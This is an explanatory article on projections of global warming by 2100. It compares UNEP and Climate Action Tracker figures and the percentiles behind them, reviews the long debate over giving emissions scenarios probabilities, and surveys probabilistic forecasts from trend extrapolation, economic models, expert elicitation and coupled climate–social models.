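Cheaper technology accounts for much of the progress, but governments helped to make it cheap. American public research in the 1970s, German and Japanese subsidies in the 1990s and 2000s, and then huge Chinese investment all drove down the price of solar power. Nobody can therefore cleanly separate the effects of climate policy and technology, let alone isolate the effect of the Paris Agreement.

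Whatever its true size, the improvement is in projected warming, and governments can still undo it. In the High scenario, they roll back their policies and warming reaches 3.3°C by 2100, which would preserve only about 0.2°C of the 0.7°C.

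## What do the figures for current policies and pledges mean?

The High scenario describes a world where governments roll back their climate policies. Every autumn, two organisations estimate how much the world would warm if governments kept their current policies, and how much if they kept the promises in their nationally determined contributions (NDCs), the climate plans they submit under the Paris Agreement. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes its estimates in the Emissions Gap Report, shortly before the annual UN climate conference. Climate Action Tracker, a research project that assesses governments' climate action, updates its estimates at around the same time.

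The figures are easy to mix up because 2.6°C has been given for both national plans and current policies. UNEP's October 2026 report gave 2.8°C for current policies and 2.6°C for national plans. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* says another UNEP report had put current policies at 2.6°C a month earlier. Climate Action Tracker followed in November with 2.7°C.

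The table gives the conditions behind the autumn figures. The first column of numbers comes from Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), and Renewable Matter's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* lists the UNEP figures.

| Condition | Climate Action Tracker: median (range) | UNEP: 66% chance of staying below |
|---|---|---|
| Policies already in force continue | 2.7°C (2.2–3.4) | 2.8°C |
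| Governments meet their targets for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C (2.1–3.2) | 2.6°C |
| They also meet their binding long-term targets | 2.1°C (1.7–2.6) | |
| They meet everything they have announced, including net-zero targets | 1.9°C (1.5–2.4) | 2.1°C |

UNEP and the Tracker define the pledges slightly differently, so the rows match only roughly. The columns also report different percentiles, which matters more.

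### From today's emissions to 2100

Analysts begin with present greenhouse gas emissions. UNEP's executive summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), gives 58.4 ± 5.5 billion tonnes for 2025. In this total, methane and the other greenhouse gases are expressed as the amount of CO2 that would cause comparable warming.

Next, analysts estimate emissions in 2030 and 2035, either from the policies in force or from the pledges. UNEP calculates that the new NDCs would cut emissions to 5–8% below the 2025 level by 2030 and 11–15% below it by 2035. Some countries' targets are so weak that their policies will keep emissions below them. For these countries, the Tracker uses the policy figure in its "targets" row too, rather than assuming that emissions will rise to the target level.

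Few governments have policies or detailed plans for the years after 2035, so analysts need a rule for extending emissions to 2100. For national plans, UNEP roughly assumes that countries deliver them and then keep making "similar efforts", in the words of Global Issues' *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (2026). Climate Action Tracker extends its near-term estimates with a range of published pathways from the IPCC's scenario database, as its *Global emissions and temperature* explains.

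A simple climate model, such as FaIR in Hausfather's runs, then turns the extended emissions into a distribution of warming. Climate Action Tracker uses MAGICC7, according to *The CAT Thermometer*.

### How much the extension rule matters

Suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2035, a little less than now. The table extends emissions from that point under four different rules and multiplies each total by the IPCC's estimate of 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes.

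| What CO2 emissions do after 2035 | Total, 2035–2100 (billion tonnes) | Added warming |
|---|---|---|
| Stay level | 2,600 | 1.2°C |
| Fall by 1% a year | about 1,900 | 0.9°C |
| Fall in a straight line to zero in 2100 | 1,300 | 0.6°C |
| Fall in a straight line to zero in 2060 | 500 | 0.2°C |

These rules are illustrations, and neither organisation uses them in this form. But they show that projected warming can differ by a full degree depending on the assumption about years that no current policy covers.

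By comparison, cuts before 2035 do little by themselves to limit warming. If emissions fell steadily from 40 to 36 billion tonnes a year between 2025 and 2035 instead of staying level, the world would emit 20 billion tonnes less over the decade, which would reduce warming by about 0.01°C. If emissions then stayed at 36 billion tonnes a year instead of 40 until 2100, the total reduction would grow to about 0.13°C. Near-term targets affect projections for 2100 mostly because analysts assume that emissions stay on the lower path.

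The Tracker's cases show the same pattern. The last three use largely the same 2030 and 2035 targets and differ mainly in what governments do afterwards, yet their estimates range from 2.6°C down to 1.9°C. Going from current policies to those near-term targets lowers the estimate by only 0.1°C.

A change in method can also be mistaken for a change in the outlook. In 2025, Climate Action Tracker's figure for current policies dropped from 2.7°C to 2.6°C. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2025) attributes this largely to a new way of extending China's emissions to 2100 rather than to new policy.

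### A median and a two-in-three chance

Climate Action Tracker reports medians, so the 2.7°C in its 2024 report *As the climate crisis worsens, the warming outlook stagnates* is equally likely to be too low or too high. UNEP usually reports the level that warming has a 66% chance of staying below, and its *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) uses this "likely chance" for all its scenarios. This suits a report about limits, because a government that wants to stay below 2°C will want better than even odds.

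Reading the number as a best estimate causes confusion, though. On UNEP's figures, warming has about a one-in-three chance of exceeding 2.8°C and a 10% chance of exceeding 3.4°C, so 2.8°C is not the ceiling that UNEP's 2025 phrase "up to 2.8°C" suggests, as Jendrischik (2026) explains in *Emissions Gap Report 2026*. Most coverage leaves this out. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reported that global commitments put the world "on course for 2.6C", without giving a percentile or mentioning that governments would first have to keep those commitments.

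UNEP's two percentiles are enough to estimate its median, using the same kind of log-normal curve as in the earlier calculations. On a normal distribution, the 66th percentile is 0.41 standard deviations above the median and the 90th is 1.28. The standard deviation of the logarithm of warming is therefore

ln(3.4 ÷ 2.8) ÷ (1.28 − 0.41) ≈ 0.22,

and the median is 2.8 × e^(−0.41 × 0.22) ≈ 2.6°C. Rounding in the published figures means it could be nearer 2.5°C. So UNEP's estimate for current policies looks 0.1°C higher than the Tracker's but is probably slightly lower.

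The next table shows four estimates for current policies on both scales. Figures marked "about" are conversions based on the spread in UNEP's figures or in Hausfather's runs.

| Estimate for current policies | Median | 66% chance of staying below |
|---|---|---|
| UNEP, October 2026 | about 2.6°C | 2.8°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, November 2025 | 2.6°C | about 2.8°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 | 2.7°C | about 2.9–3.0°C |
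| Medium scenario, Hausfather | 2.9°C | about 3.1°C |

The first two rows probably agree because UNEP's 2026 report uses the Tracker's 2025 data, which the Tracker mentions in a footnote. The two estimates should therefore not count as separate confirmations. UNEP's September figure of 2.6°C would also fit if it was a median, but the news report does not give its percentile.

Converting the percentiles does not remove every difference. UNEP's 2.6°C for national plans corresponds to a median of about 2.4°C, while the Tracker's median for 2030 and 2035 targets is 2.6°C. The remaining 0.2°C may come from different extension rules or from differences in which pledges each organisation counts.

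UNEP also uses two percentiles within one report. Its new benchmark, the lowest path to 1.5°C that it still considers possible, has a 66% chance of limiting peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and about a 50% chance of bringing warming back to 1.5°C by 2100. The median for current policies is about 1.1°C above the benchmark's median of 1.5°C. Subtracting 1.5°C from UNEP's 2.8°C for current policies gives 1.3°C because 2.8°C is a 66% level rather than a median.

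### From 3.6°C to 2.7°C, and up again

Before governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the Tracker projected 3.6°C for current policies. By 2021 its estimate was 2.7°C. Some of that drop could reflect changes in method, but it is far too large to come from rounding. It is also consistent with the growth of solar power, which the world has added seven times faster since the agreement than analysts anticipated, according to Renewable Matter.

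The Tracker's estimate stayed at 2.7°C from 2021 to 2024, dipped to 2.6°C in 2025 and returned to 2.7°C in 2026. The Tracker attributes the latest rise mostly to updated historical data and refined policy projections, which narrowed the range of possible emissions, and not to major policy changes. The 2025 dip came largely from China's extension rule, so neither change is much evidence of what governments did. The Tracker says climate action has "essentially stalled for five consecutive years".

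UNEP's estimate for current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025 and stayed there in 2026. UNEP attributed about a third of the 0.3°C drop to changes in method. A change of 0.1°C from one year to the next in either organisation's figures is about the size of an ordinary revision, so it is weak evidence of progress or failure.

The outlook for pledges worsened more clearly. UNEP's estimate for full implementation of the NDCs rose from 2.3–2.5°C in 2025 to 2.6°C in 2026, and its most ambitious case rose from 1.9°C to 2.1°C. Global Issues attributes this to the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and revised estimates of past emissions. The Tracker calculated that removing the US targets adds only 0.06–0.07°C, so the revised data may account for much of the rest.

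The gap in UNEP's Emissions Gap Report also depends on a choice of method. It is the difference between the emissions countries have pledged for a given year and the emissions on a path that meets the temperature goal. For 2035, UNEP puts the gap to its 1.5°C path at 16 billion tonnes if countries fully implement their NDCs, including the parts that depend on outside support. Measured against the path used the previous year, which assumed that emissions began falling in 2020, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes. The new path starts in 2025 and allows more warming before temperatures fall. The 9 billion tonne difference comes from this change of path, not from stronger pledges.

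### A review of current-policy studies

*An assessment of current policy scenarios over the 21st century*, a 2025 review by Hausfather, covers other research groups' estimates for current policies from the previous five years. The median was 2.7°C in 2100, and 90% of the studies' central estimates fell between 2.3°C and 3.0°C. Hausfather put studies of 2030 pledges, studies of net-zero commitments, and studies that limited future emissions in some other way into three separate groups. The review does not describe a search procedure or give some studies more weight than others.

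The 2.3–3.0°C range shows how much analysts' central estimates differ. It is not a 90% range for warming, because it leaves out the uncertainty within each study. When Hausfather included the studies' uncertainty about emissions and the climate, the typical range widened to 1.9–3.7°C. This is not strictly a 5–95% range either, because it runs from the median of the studies' lower ends to the median of their upper ends, and the studies may not all have used the same probability range. Their upper ends varied from 3.2°C to 4.4°C.

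The review is good evidence that a central estimate of 4°C or more is now inconsistent with research on current policies. Most of its emissions paths are close to, or slightly below, the IPCC's intermediate scenario, SSP2-4.5. It is weaker evidence for 2.7°C in particular, because it cites both the Tracker's and UNEP's estimates, and many studies depend on similar models and data and so could share errors. Hausfather also points out that a 2021 study may not reflect the policies and technology of 2024. The newer Medium scenario, at 2.9°C, is near the top of the range of central estimates.

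### What the condition leaves open

Like the Medium scenario, a current-policy estimate is a projection, not a forecast. It assumes that today's policies stay in place, but this condition is hard to define because emissions can still change. Solar panels and batteries, for example, can keep getting cheaper without any new law, so analysts have to guess future costs as well as work out what today's laws will do in the 2080s.

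The Tracker's 2015 estimate of 3.6°C could have been sound for the policies of that year, but anyone who treated it as a forecast would have had to lower it by almost a degree within six years. Hausfather's review therefore treats current-policy scenarios as neither a ceiling nor a floor. It judges emissions below those scenarios considerably more likely than frozen policies, because policy has strengthened in the past and technology has progressed faster than expected.

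That argument is weaker now than when Hausfather made it. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, and the Tracker lists Canada and New Zealand as also rolling back climate policy. Five years without a clear fall in the Tracker's estimate also suggest that strengthening is not automatic. The longer record is still a reason to expect some further progress, but it does not show how likely it is.

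The Tracker's pledge figure of 1.9°C would require every government to deliver everything it has announced, including net-zero targets decades away, when most of the ministers who set them will be out of office. It is therefore best read as a measure of what the promises add up to. The 0.8°C difference between it and the 2.7°C for current policies is the warming that depends on governments carrying out promises they have not yet put into effect.

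## Should scenarios be given probabilities?

Anyone forecasting warming has to judge how likely governments are to keep their promises. Climate researchers routinely assign probabilities to how the climate responds to given emissions, but they have argued since 2001 about whether to assign them to the emissions too.

### The dispute of 2001

In its 2000 report on the SRES scenarios, the IPCC said none of them was "most likely", "central" or a "best guess". It called accurate prediction of emissions "virtually impossible" because emissions depend on population growth, economic development and technological progress, which interact in ways that researchers poorly understand. The writing team as a whole had no view on the scenarios' probabilities, but it noticed that individuals and interest groups who read the drafts had their own views, and it hoped this would start an open discussion.

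The discussion started in *Nature* in May 2001, when the Stanford climatologist Stephen Schneider (2001) argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* that people must assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it. Schneider (2006) argued at greater length in *Climate Change* that politicians need the odds of warming as well as its consequences to rank it against housing, security and clean water. If scientists don't supply the odds, politicians will guess what scientists think. Schneider's favourite comparison was an asteroid ten kilometres wide. An impact would be catastrophic, but nobody makes preventing one a top priority, because the odds are about one in 100 million per year.

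Two of the SRES authors, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied in July. *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of trying to guess the most likely one. Later that year, John Reilly and colleagues in *Science*, and Barrie Pittock, Roger Jones and Chris Mitchell in *Nature*, sided with Schneider.

The dispute is partly about what a scenario's probability would mean. As Schneider acknowledged, the chance that emissions follow any one path exactly is zero, because there are so many possible paths. A 20% weight for the High scenario must therefore apply to a band of paths, such as all those that end up closer to High than to any other scenario in the set. The weight is not the probability of High's storyline of rivalry between regions, since a quite different world could emit the same amount.

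### Can anyone forecast a choice?

Emissions in 2080 depend on laws that nobody has passed yet, and a forecast might affect whether they pass. If governments believed a forecast of 3.5°C and cut emissions in response, the forecast would turn out too high.

This is awkward but does not make a forecast impossible. Suppose warming would reach 3.2°C if governments ignored all forecasts, and that each degree by which the published forecast exceeds 2°C prompts cuts worth 0.2°C. The forecast *F* that still comes true after governments react is the solution of

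*F* = 3.2 − 0.2 × (*F* − 2),

which is 3.0°C. The real trouble is the 0.2, an invented figure that nobody knows how to measure. So the objection comes down to ignorance about politics, which might justify a wide forecast but doesn't rule one out. Roger Jones, who had signed the *Nature* letter with Pittock, also thought human choice could fit within a probabilistic framework, and Jones (2004), in *Incorporating Agency Into Climate Change Risk Assessments*, treated it as an advantage in managing the risk.

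The objection matters more for some users of scenarios than for others. An engineer designing a bridge can't influence global emissions and may as well treat them like the weather. But the head of government of a large emitter can influence them and needs to know what happens if they act. A single probability for global emissions would instead partly reflect how likely that leader is to act.

For that second kind of user, probabilities that depend on a stated emissions path are more useful. Schneider and Mastrandrea (2005), in *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways*, took paths that stabilize greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 500 or 600 parts per million of CO2. They ran each path through a simple climate model many times, drawing climate sensitivity from published distributions, and compared the warming with several possible thresholds for "dangerous"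 climate change. These included the European Union's limit of 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures and a distribution of thresholds with a median of 2.85°C above the temperature at the time. Paths that overshot their final concentration by 100 parts per million before returning to it were significantly more likely to cross a threshold, even though the eventual warming was the same. Because the model was so simple, they wanted readers to take the method seriously but not the exact numbers. Schneider was the best-known advocate of scenario probabilities, but this analysis was useful without assigning any probabilities to the paths themselves.

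The objection was also weaker in 2001 than it is now, because the SRES scenarios excluded climate policy, the choice that a climate forecast is most likely to influence. The seven CMIP7 scenarios differ mainly in climate policy, so the probability of any one of them depends largely on what governments choose.

### Experts without a shared model

*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) uses the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities of its inputs, or the values for ranking the results. Emissions to 2100 seem to meet all three conditions. The two estimates of how likely RCP8.5 was, 5% and 35%, show how widely experts can disagree, even allowing for the slight difference in the questions they were answering.

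Schneider answered that every probability about the future is partly subjective, including those for the climate, so the question is whose probabilities to use. His argument is limited but correct. The IPCC's range for climate sensitivity also rests on expert judgement, and hardly anyone wants the IPCC to withdraw it.

But the two kinds of judgement rest on very different evidence. The physics of clouds will be the same in 2090 as it is today, so observations of the present and past can narrow the range for sensitivity. Lempert and colleagues point out that the forces behind emissions change over time and depend on one another, and that the 21st century may differ from the 20th as much as the 20th did from the 19th. The asteroid comparison has the same weakness, because scientists can estimate the odds of an impact from past impacts but have no comparable record for 21st-century emissions.

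Schneider regularly asked audiences whether a world of egalitarian sharing (the SRES scenario B1) was more probable than one of fossil-fuelled personal gain (A1FI). Of the thousands of hands he saw, no more than half a dozen went up for B1, and he concluded that greed trumps equity. The audiences may have been right about greed, but solar panels can get cheap in a greedy world too, and the vote now looks like a poor judgement about emissions. A1FI leads to median warming of 4.6°C in Hausfather's runs, the same as SSP5-8.5, whose emissions the CMIP7 designers now call implausible.

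None of this is a good reason to publish no probabilities. Lempert and colleagues were resisting a proposal that the IPCC's next assessment give probability distributions representing a scientific consensus, which would mislead where there is no consensus. Publishing the 5% and the 35% side by side, with the names of the people behind each, would not mislead readers. It would show them how little the experts agree, which they would have to guess if the scenarios had no probabilities.

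### False solidity and silence

Lempert and colleagues also worry about people treating an abstract number as a fact about the world, a mistake the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness". A decision-maker who reads "12%" may not notice that it summarizes a few people's hunches.

One of Schneider's own figures shows how easily this happens. He estimated a more than 1%, and perhaps more than 10%, chance that emissions would follow A1FI and that climate sensitivity would be at or above its 90th percentile. But sensitivity has only a 10% chance of being that high, so the combined probability could not exceed 10% even if A1FI were certain. For it to reach 1%, A1FI would need a probability of at least 10%.

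Less precise probabilities would reduce the problem. The definitions published with the IPCC's 2007 assessment of impacts allow probabilities to be "imprecise or qualitative" and to depend on stated assumptions. Giving a scenario a probability between 5% and 35% is a much weaker claim than giving it 12%, but it is still more informative than giving no probability.

Leaving scenarios without probabilities can also mislead people. In 2001 the IPCC's Working Group III, which assesses ways to limit emissions, wrote that readers should consider six illustrative SRES scenarios "equally sound". Schneider recalls that almost all the SRES authors defended the phrase at a meeting in Marrakech. "Sound" describes how well a scenario is built, but readers can easily take "equally sound" to mean "equally likely". Wigley and Raper gave every scenario the same weight that year for lack of a better option.

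Equal weighting still requires a choice between weighting scenarios equally and weighting families of storylines equally. Three of the six illustrative scenarios belong to the A1 family, and the other three families have one each. Weighting the six scenarios equally gives the A1 family a 50% probability and A1FI about 17%. Weighting the four families equally, and then the scenarios within each, gives the A1 family 25% and A1FI about 8%.

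RCP8.5 is stronger evidence against refusing to assign probabilities. It had no official probability, and that didn't stop many people from treating it as the expected future for a decade. It's less clear that a probability would have stopped them, because readers who dropped "high-emission" from "high-emission business as usual" might have dropped a percentage just as easily.

### Starting from the decision

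Nakicenovic, who had argued in 2001 against guessing the most likely outcome, is also the second author of the paper by Lempert and colleagues, which proposes a way around the dispute. The usual procedure, which they call "predict-then-act", starts with the probabilities of different futures and then picks the policy with the best expected result. They suggest reversing the order. Analysts first run each available policy through a very large number of plausible futures and sort these into futures where the policy does well and futures where it does badly. Then they look for cheap ways to protect the policy in the bad futures. They consider probability only at the end, when they ask how likely the bad futures would have to be for another policy to become the better choice.

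For example, a town is replacing its storm drains with pipes that have to last until 2100. Heavy rain will overwhelm small pipes if warming exceeds 3°C. The town can also lay small pipes and set aside land for holding ponds, which it can dig later if it needs them. The costs, in millions, are invented and include flood damage.

| Option | Cost if warming stays below 3°C | Cost if warming exceeds 3°C | Cheapest on average if the chance of exceeding 3°C is |
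|---|---|---|---|
| Small pipes | 10 | 40 | below 11% |
| Small pipes, land set aside for ponds | 12 | 24 | 11–67% |
| Large pipes | 20 | 20 | above 67% |

The limits in the last column are the probabilities at which two options have the same average cost. If *p* is the chance of exceeding 3°C, small pipes cost 10 + 30*p* on average and the option with land costs 12 + 12*p*. These are equal when *p* is 2/18, or about 11%.

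Log-normal curves like those used earlier give about a 2% chance of exceeding 3°C under the Low scenario, 43% under Medium and 71% under High. A planner who took Low as the forecast would lay small pipes, and one who took High would lay large ones. With weights of 20% for Low, 60% for Medium and 20% for High, the chance is about 40%. With more hopeful weights of 50%, 45% and 5%, it is about 24%. Two people who disagree that much about climate policy should still both choose small pipes and spare land. To prefer small pipes alone, someone would have to be more than three-quarters sure of Low, even if they put all the remaining weight on Medium. The town can probably decide whether it is that sure without asking an expert for a distribution.

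It works this neatly because the spare land gives the town a cheap hedge. Without it, the choice between small and large pipes would depend on whether the chance of exceeding 3°C is above one-third. One set of weights puts the chance above that level and the other puts it below, so the disagreement about emissions would decide what the town builds. Lempert and colleagues accept this limit and think the usual procedure is probably more useful where there are few opportunities to hedge, or where science can firmly set the bounds of the problem.

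In a study by Lempert and Schlesinger of how fast to cut emissions in the near term, the choice of strategy depended on just two probabilities, those of drastic damage from climate change and of high climate variability. It was largely insensitive to the other uncertainties in the analysis.

The method still depends on subjective judgement. Analysts choose the models, the ranges of the inputs and the policies to compare. Lempert and colleagues say their method is in many respects more subjective, because people have to decide openly which futures they will stay vulnerable to. They want reviewers to ask which plausible futures the analysts left out. A wide range of scenarios suits this method, since the High scenario can expose a weak plan whatever the scenario's probability.

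### Where the 2026 designers stand

Van Vuuren and colleagues assign no probabilities to the seven CMIP7 scenarios. They cite several recent attempts at probabilistic emissions projections, including Liu and Raftery's, and say that such studies can provide valuable insights, but object that the studies require methodological choices and subjective judgements that are "not widely shared across the community". This argument from deep uncertainty is the strongest of those against assigning probabilities.

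They do not go as far as the SRES team, which said it had no judgement on probability. They ruled out the emissions of SSP5-8.5 as implausible, and they expect people to consider High and Very Low less likely than the scenarios in between. Both are judgements about probability, even without numbers.

The ranking rules out equal weights but does little to constrain the upper tail. It is consistent with a weight of 15% for High, which would add about two percentage points to the chance of passing 4°C, or a weight of 1%, which would add about a seventh of a point.

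Van Vuuren and colleagues leave it to other researchers to estimate the scenarios' likelihoods from the final emissions. This has a practical advantage, because a climate model run of the High scenario stays valid however likely High turns out to be, so researchers can revise the likelihoods every year without repeating months of computing. But until they publish likelihoods for these seven scenarios, a forecast of warming has to rely on separate studies that include such judgements.

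## How much warming do forecasts with probabilities expect?

Since 2021, forecasts that put probabilities on emissions as well as on the climate's response have had medians of about 2.4–2.8°C of warming by 2100. Older medians were higher, at 3.2°C in 2017 and as much as 5.1°C in 2009. These studies all run many emissions paths and pool the results, but researchers use very different methods to decide how likely each path is. Some extend past trends, while others fit an economic model to history, ask experts, or simulate how voters and governments might react to warming.

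### Extending past trends

A country's CO2 emissions equal its population times its income per person times its carbon intensity (the CO2 it emits per dollar of income). In *Less than 2 °C warming by 2100 unlikely* (2017), Raftery, Zimmer and colleagues forecast these three factors statistically for about 150 countries and multiplied them together.

For population, they used the United Nations' probabilistic projections, which had a median of 11.2 billion people in 2100. For income, they treated the United States as the frontier, growing at a steady average rate with random variation, and let other countries catch up at their own pace. Carbon intensity had already peaked in most countries, so they fitted a steady percentage decline to the years after each peak. They also assumed that the settings for all countries come from one worldwide distribution, so data from other countries help estimate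 the settings for a country with patchy data.

They fitted all this to data from 1960 to 2010, simulated many possible futures, and turned total emissions into warming with the IPCC's estimate of warming per tonne. The median was 3.2°C, with a 90% range of 2.0–4.9°C and a 5% chance of staying below 2°C. (They call this range "likely", which in the IPCC's vocabulary needs only 66%.)

Income per person accounted for 50% of the uncertainty about emissions in 2100, carbon intensity for 48% and population for 2%. Population matters so little because most population growth is expected in Sub-Saharan Africa, which would produce only about 6% of the world's emissions at the end of the century even if its economy grew 21-fold.

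The forecast does not include future laws, but it extends trends in data that already reflect decades of climate policy. It therefore assumes that governments and engineers will keep making progress at roughly the historical pace. That is more optimistic than a current-policy estimate, which assumes policy stays fixed. Raftery and colleagues say their forecast is not "business as usual". They left out the possibility of a sudden mass switch to cheap clean energy because they considered it too speculative.

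They tested the method by fitting it to data up to 1980, 1990 and 2000 and forecasting emissions up to 2010 each time. Actual emissions fell within all three 90% ranges, though China's boom after 2000 pushed them well above the medians. The longest of these tests covers 30 years, while the forecast covers 90.

### What newer data changed

Raftery's group has updated the forecast several times. With data to 2015, the median fell to 2.8°C and the range to 2.1–3.9°C, according to *Limiting warming to 2 C requires emissions reductions 80% above Paris Agreement*, Raftery's article about his 2021 paper with Peiran Liu. *Mitigation efforts to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and meet the Paris Agreement* (Jiang, Shi and Raftery, 2025) uses data to 2024 and gives a median of 2.4°C and a range of 1.7–3.2°C.

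Only about half of that last drop came from new information about the world. When Jiang and colleagues reran the forecast on data to 2015 with their revised method, the median was already 2.6°C. The main revision was to replace warming per tonne from an older set of climate models with the IPCC's 2021 estimate. The chance of staying below 2°C rose from 5% in the 2021 paper to 17% in the 2025 one because of the revised method, which gave 18% even on the old data. The real improvement was in the chance of more than 3°C, which fell from 26% to 9%.

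The same paper checked the old forecast against what happened from 2015 to 2024. The median forecast was for emissions to rise by 5.3%, and they rose by 5.6%. The forecast was this close because two errors cancelled out. Carbon intensity fell by 25% instead of 20%, while the world economy grew by 41%, when the forecast medians imply about 32%. Together, the actual changes give 1.41 × 0.75 = 1.06, or about 6% more emissions.

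With data to 2015, the 90% range for annual emissions in 2100 was 15–71 billion tonnes of CO2. With nine more years of data, it was 7–25 billion, and the new median was 64% below the 2024 level, or roughly 14 billion. The new median is therefore just below the old 90% range. That should happen rarely if the old range reflected the uncertainty accurately, so either that range was too narrow or the update reacts too strongly to one decade of good progress on carbon intensity.

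The new range looks too narrow as well. Emissions in the Medium scenario, where policies stay as they were in 2025, are still 34 billion tonnes in 2100, well above its upper end. Medium counts land use and the forecast does not, but the gap is too big for that to explain. (Jiang and colleagues also write at one point that uncertainty about temperature fell by 75%. Their own figures give 36%. The 75% refers to emissions in 2100, and even there 56 to 18 billion tonnes is a drop of about 68%.)

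### The same emissions with a different climate

In the group's next paper, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated warming twice for the same 1,000 emissions paths, changing only the assumed warming per tonne. With the IPCC's 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, the median was 2.39°C (90% range 1.73–3.16°C). With their own estimate of 0.58°C, which comes from weighting climate models by their fit to recent temperatures, the median was 2.67°C (2.12–3.34°C).

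The two medians differ by less than 0.3°C, but the chances of crossing a given threshold differ a lot. Fitting a bell curve to each half of the second range gives about a 20% chance of passing 3°C and about a 2% chance of staying below 2°C. The same method gives the first range about a 10% chance of passing 3°C and about a 17% chance of staying below 2°C, close to the published chances.

The higher figure is probably the better forecast of total warming, because the IPCC's slope covers only CO2 and the forecast doesn't separately add the effects of other substances. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues defended leaving out those effects on the grounds that cumulative CO2 explains over 90% of the variation in projected temperature across climate models. But those models include the other substances, so the argument supports using 0.58°C.

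### An economic model fitted to a century of data

Extending trends doesn't explain why carbon intensity falls. Srikrishnan, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Highest CO2 Emissions Scenarios Are Extreme Given Observations and Expert Judgements*, instead used a small global integrated assessment model. In the model, population grows and levels off, and output depends on labour, capital and productivity. Energy technologies replace one another along S-shaped curves, from one that resembles coal to one that resembles oil and gas to one with no emissions. The researchers treated the unknown quantities as random and kept combinations that fit long records of population, income and emissions, and expert assessments of future growth and emissions. They assumed no climate policy beyond what was already in force and no removal of CO2 from the air.

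Median cumulative emissions from 2018 to 2100 were about 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon, or 4,400 billion tonnes of CO2, with a 90% range of roughly 2,600–6,600 billion tonnes of CO2. Less than 1% of the runs had higher emissions than SSP5-8.5. The study did not calculate a distribution of warming.

Incomes grew more slowly than in the 2017 statistical forecast (1.2% a year against 1.8%), but emissions were higher because carbon intensity fell more slowly (1.0% a year against 1.9%). Much of this result depends on when zero-carbon technology is assumed to supply half the market. Before looking at the data, the researchers gave only a 2.5% chance that this would happen before 2050, and considered 2100 the most likely date. They found that this date affected total emissions more than any other single quantity, and historical data provide little evidence about it because the technology is so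 new.

The median now looks much too high. Even after subtracting emissions from 2018–2023, it exceeds the 3,820 billion tonnes of the High scenario. The researchers seem to have revised it, since Hausfather cites the version published in 2022 as evidence that emissions under current policies are close to or slightly below SSP2-4.5 (about 2,750 billion tonnes). The 2021 numbers are best treated as outdated, but the conclusion that SSP5-8.5 is an extreme case still holds.

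### Asking experts

Experts can consider things that historical data don't show, such as a coming climate law or a cheaper battery. Resources for the Future (RFF), a research institute in Washington, asked experts how fast population, income and emissions per unit of income would change, and told them to include their views on future climate policy. It turned their answers into 10,000 equally likely emissions paths running to 2300.

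In the median path, the world emits 17 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2100. The 5th percentile is below zero and the 95th is about 73 billion tonnes. Sarofim and colleagues compared these paths with Liu and Raftery's and found similar upper ends, but Liu and Raftery's median was almost twice as high. Liu and Raftery extrapolate the decline in carbon intensity, which never quite reaches zero that way, while the experts behind these paths can allow for policy that succeeds completely.

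The weakness of asking experts is that the result depends on who answers and how researchers pool the answers. When experts compare possible ranges of emissions in 2100 two at a time, their individual answers differ widely, but they agree that some parts of the overall range are much more likely than others.

### Ten million runs

Sarofim and colleagues ran each RFF path through FaIR with 1,001 different settings, producing 10,010,000 equally probable outcomes. The RFF paths cover only CO2, methane and nitrous oxide, so the researchers filled in other gases and aerosols from published scenarios with similar CO2 emissions.

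The study focused mainly on radiative forcing. Its median estimate for 2100 was 5.1 watts per square metre, with a 5–95% range of 3.3–7.1. The table gives the chance of exceeding several levels.

| Year | Above 2.6 W/m² | Above 4.5 | Above 6.0 | Above 7.0 | Above 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2100 | 99% | 68% | 25% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 2150 | 95% | 65% | 37% | 22% | 7% |
| 2300 | 86% | 62% | 43% | 32% | 20% |

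RCP8.5 and RCP2.6, the top and bottom of the 2011 set, therefore cover almost the whole distribution for 2100, with about 0.5% above RCP8.5 and 1% below RCP2.6. The distribution widens after 2100. By 2300 there is a 20% chance of more than 8.5 and a 14% chance of less than 2.6, because emissions continue for another century in some paths, while in others people remove more CO2 than they emit.

Median projected warming in 2100 is 2.8°C, with a 5–95% range of 1.7–4.2°C and a 12% chance of staying below 2°C. In the median case, the world passes 2°C in 2050.

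Sarofim and colleagues advise some scepticism about the probabilities, particularly in the tails. FaIR leaves out thawing permafrost, and experts have little basis for estimating 1-in-100 outcomes. The middle of the distribution is much better supported than the 0.5% figure.

They also compare their median with the 5.1°C median of a 2009 forecast by Andrei Sokolov and colleagues. They attribute most of the fall to lower expected emissions because of technology and policy. But the 2009 forecast excluded climate policy, as its title indicates, while the RFF experts were told to include it. Some of the fall therefore comes from this difference in assumptions, though it is hard to say how much without rerunning the old forecast with climate policy included.

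### Letting warming change politics

In nearly all climate modelling, policy is an input chosen beforehand. Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, tried to model it instead by linking seven feedbacks between the climate and society. For instance, people who notice warming may support climate policy, and governments may then respond to them quickly or slowly.

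Moore and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations, using observations to rule out some of the possible settings, and sorted the runs into five groups by their policies and emissions. Average warming in the groups ranged from 1.8°C to 3.6°C above the 1880–1910 level. Nearly half of the runs were in one group, which warmed by about 2.3°C, according to Skeptical Science's *New study offers a glimmer of hope for climate solutions success*.

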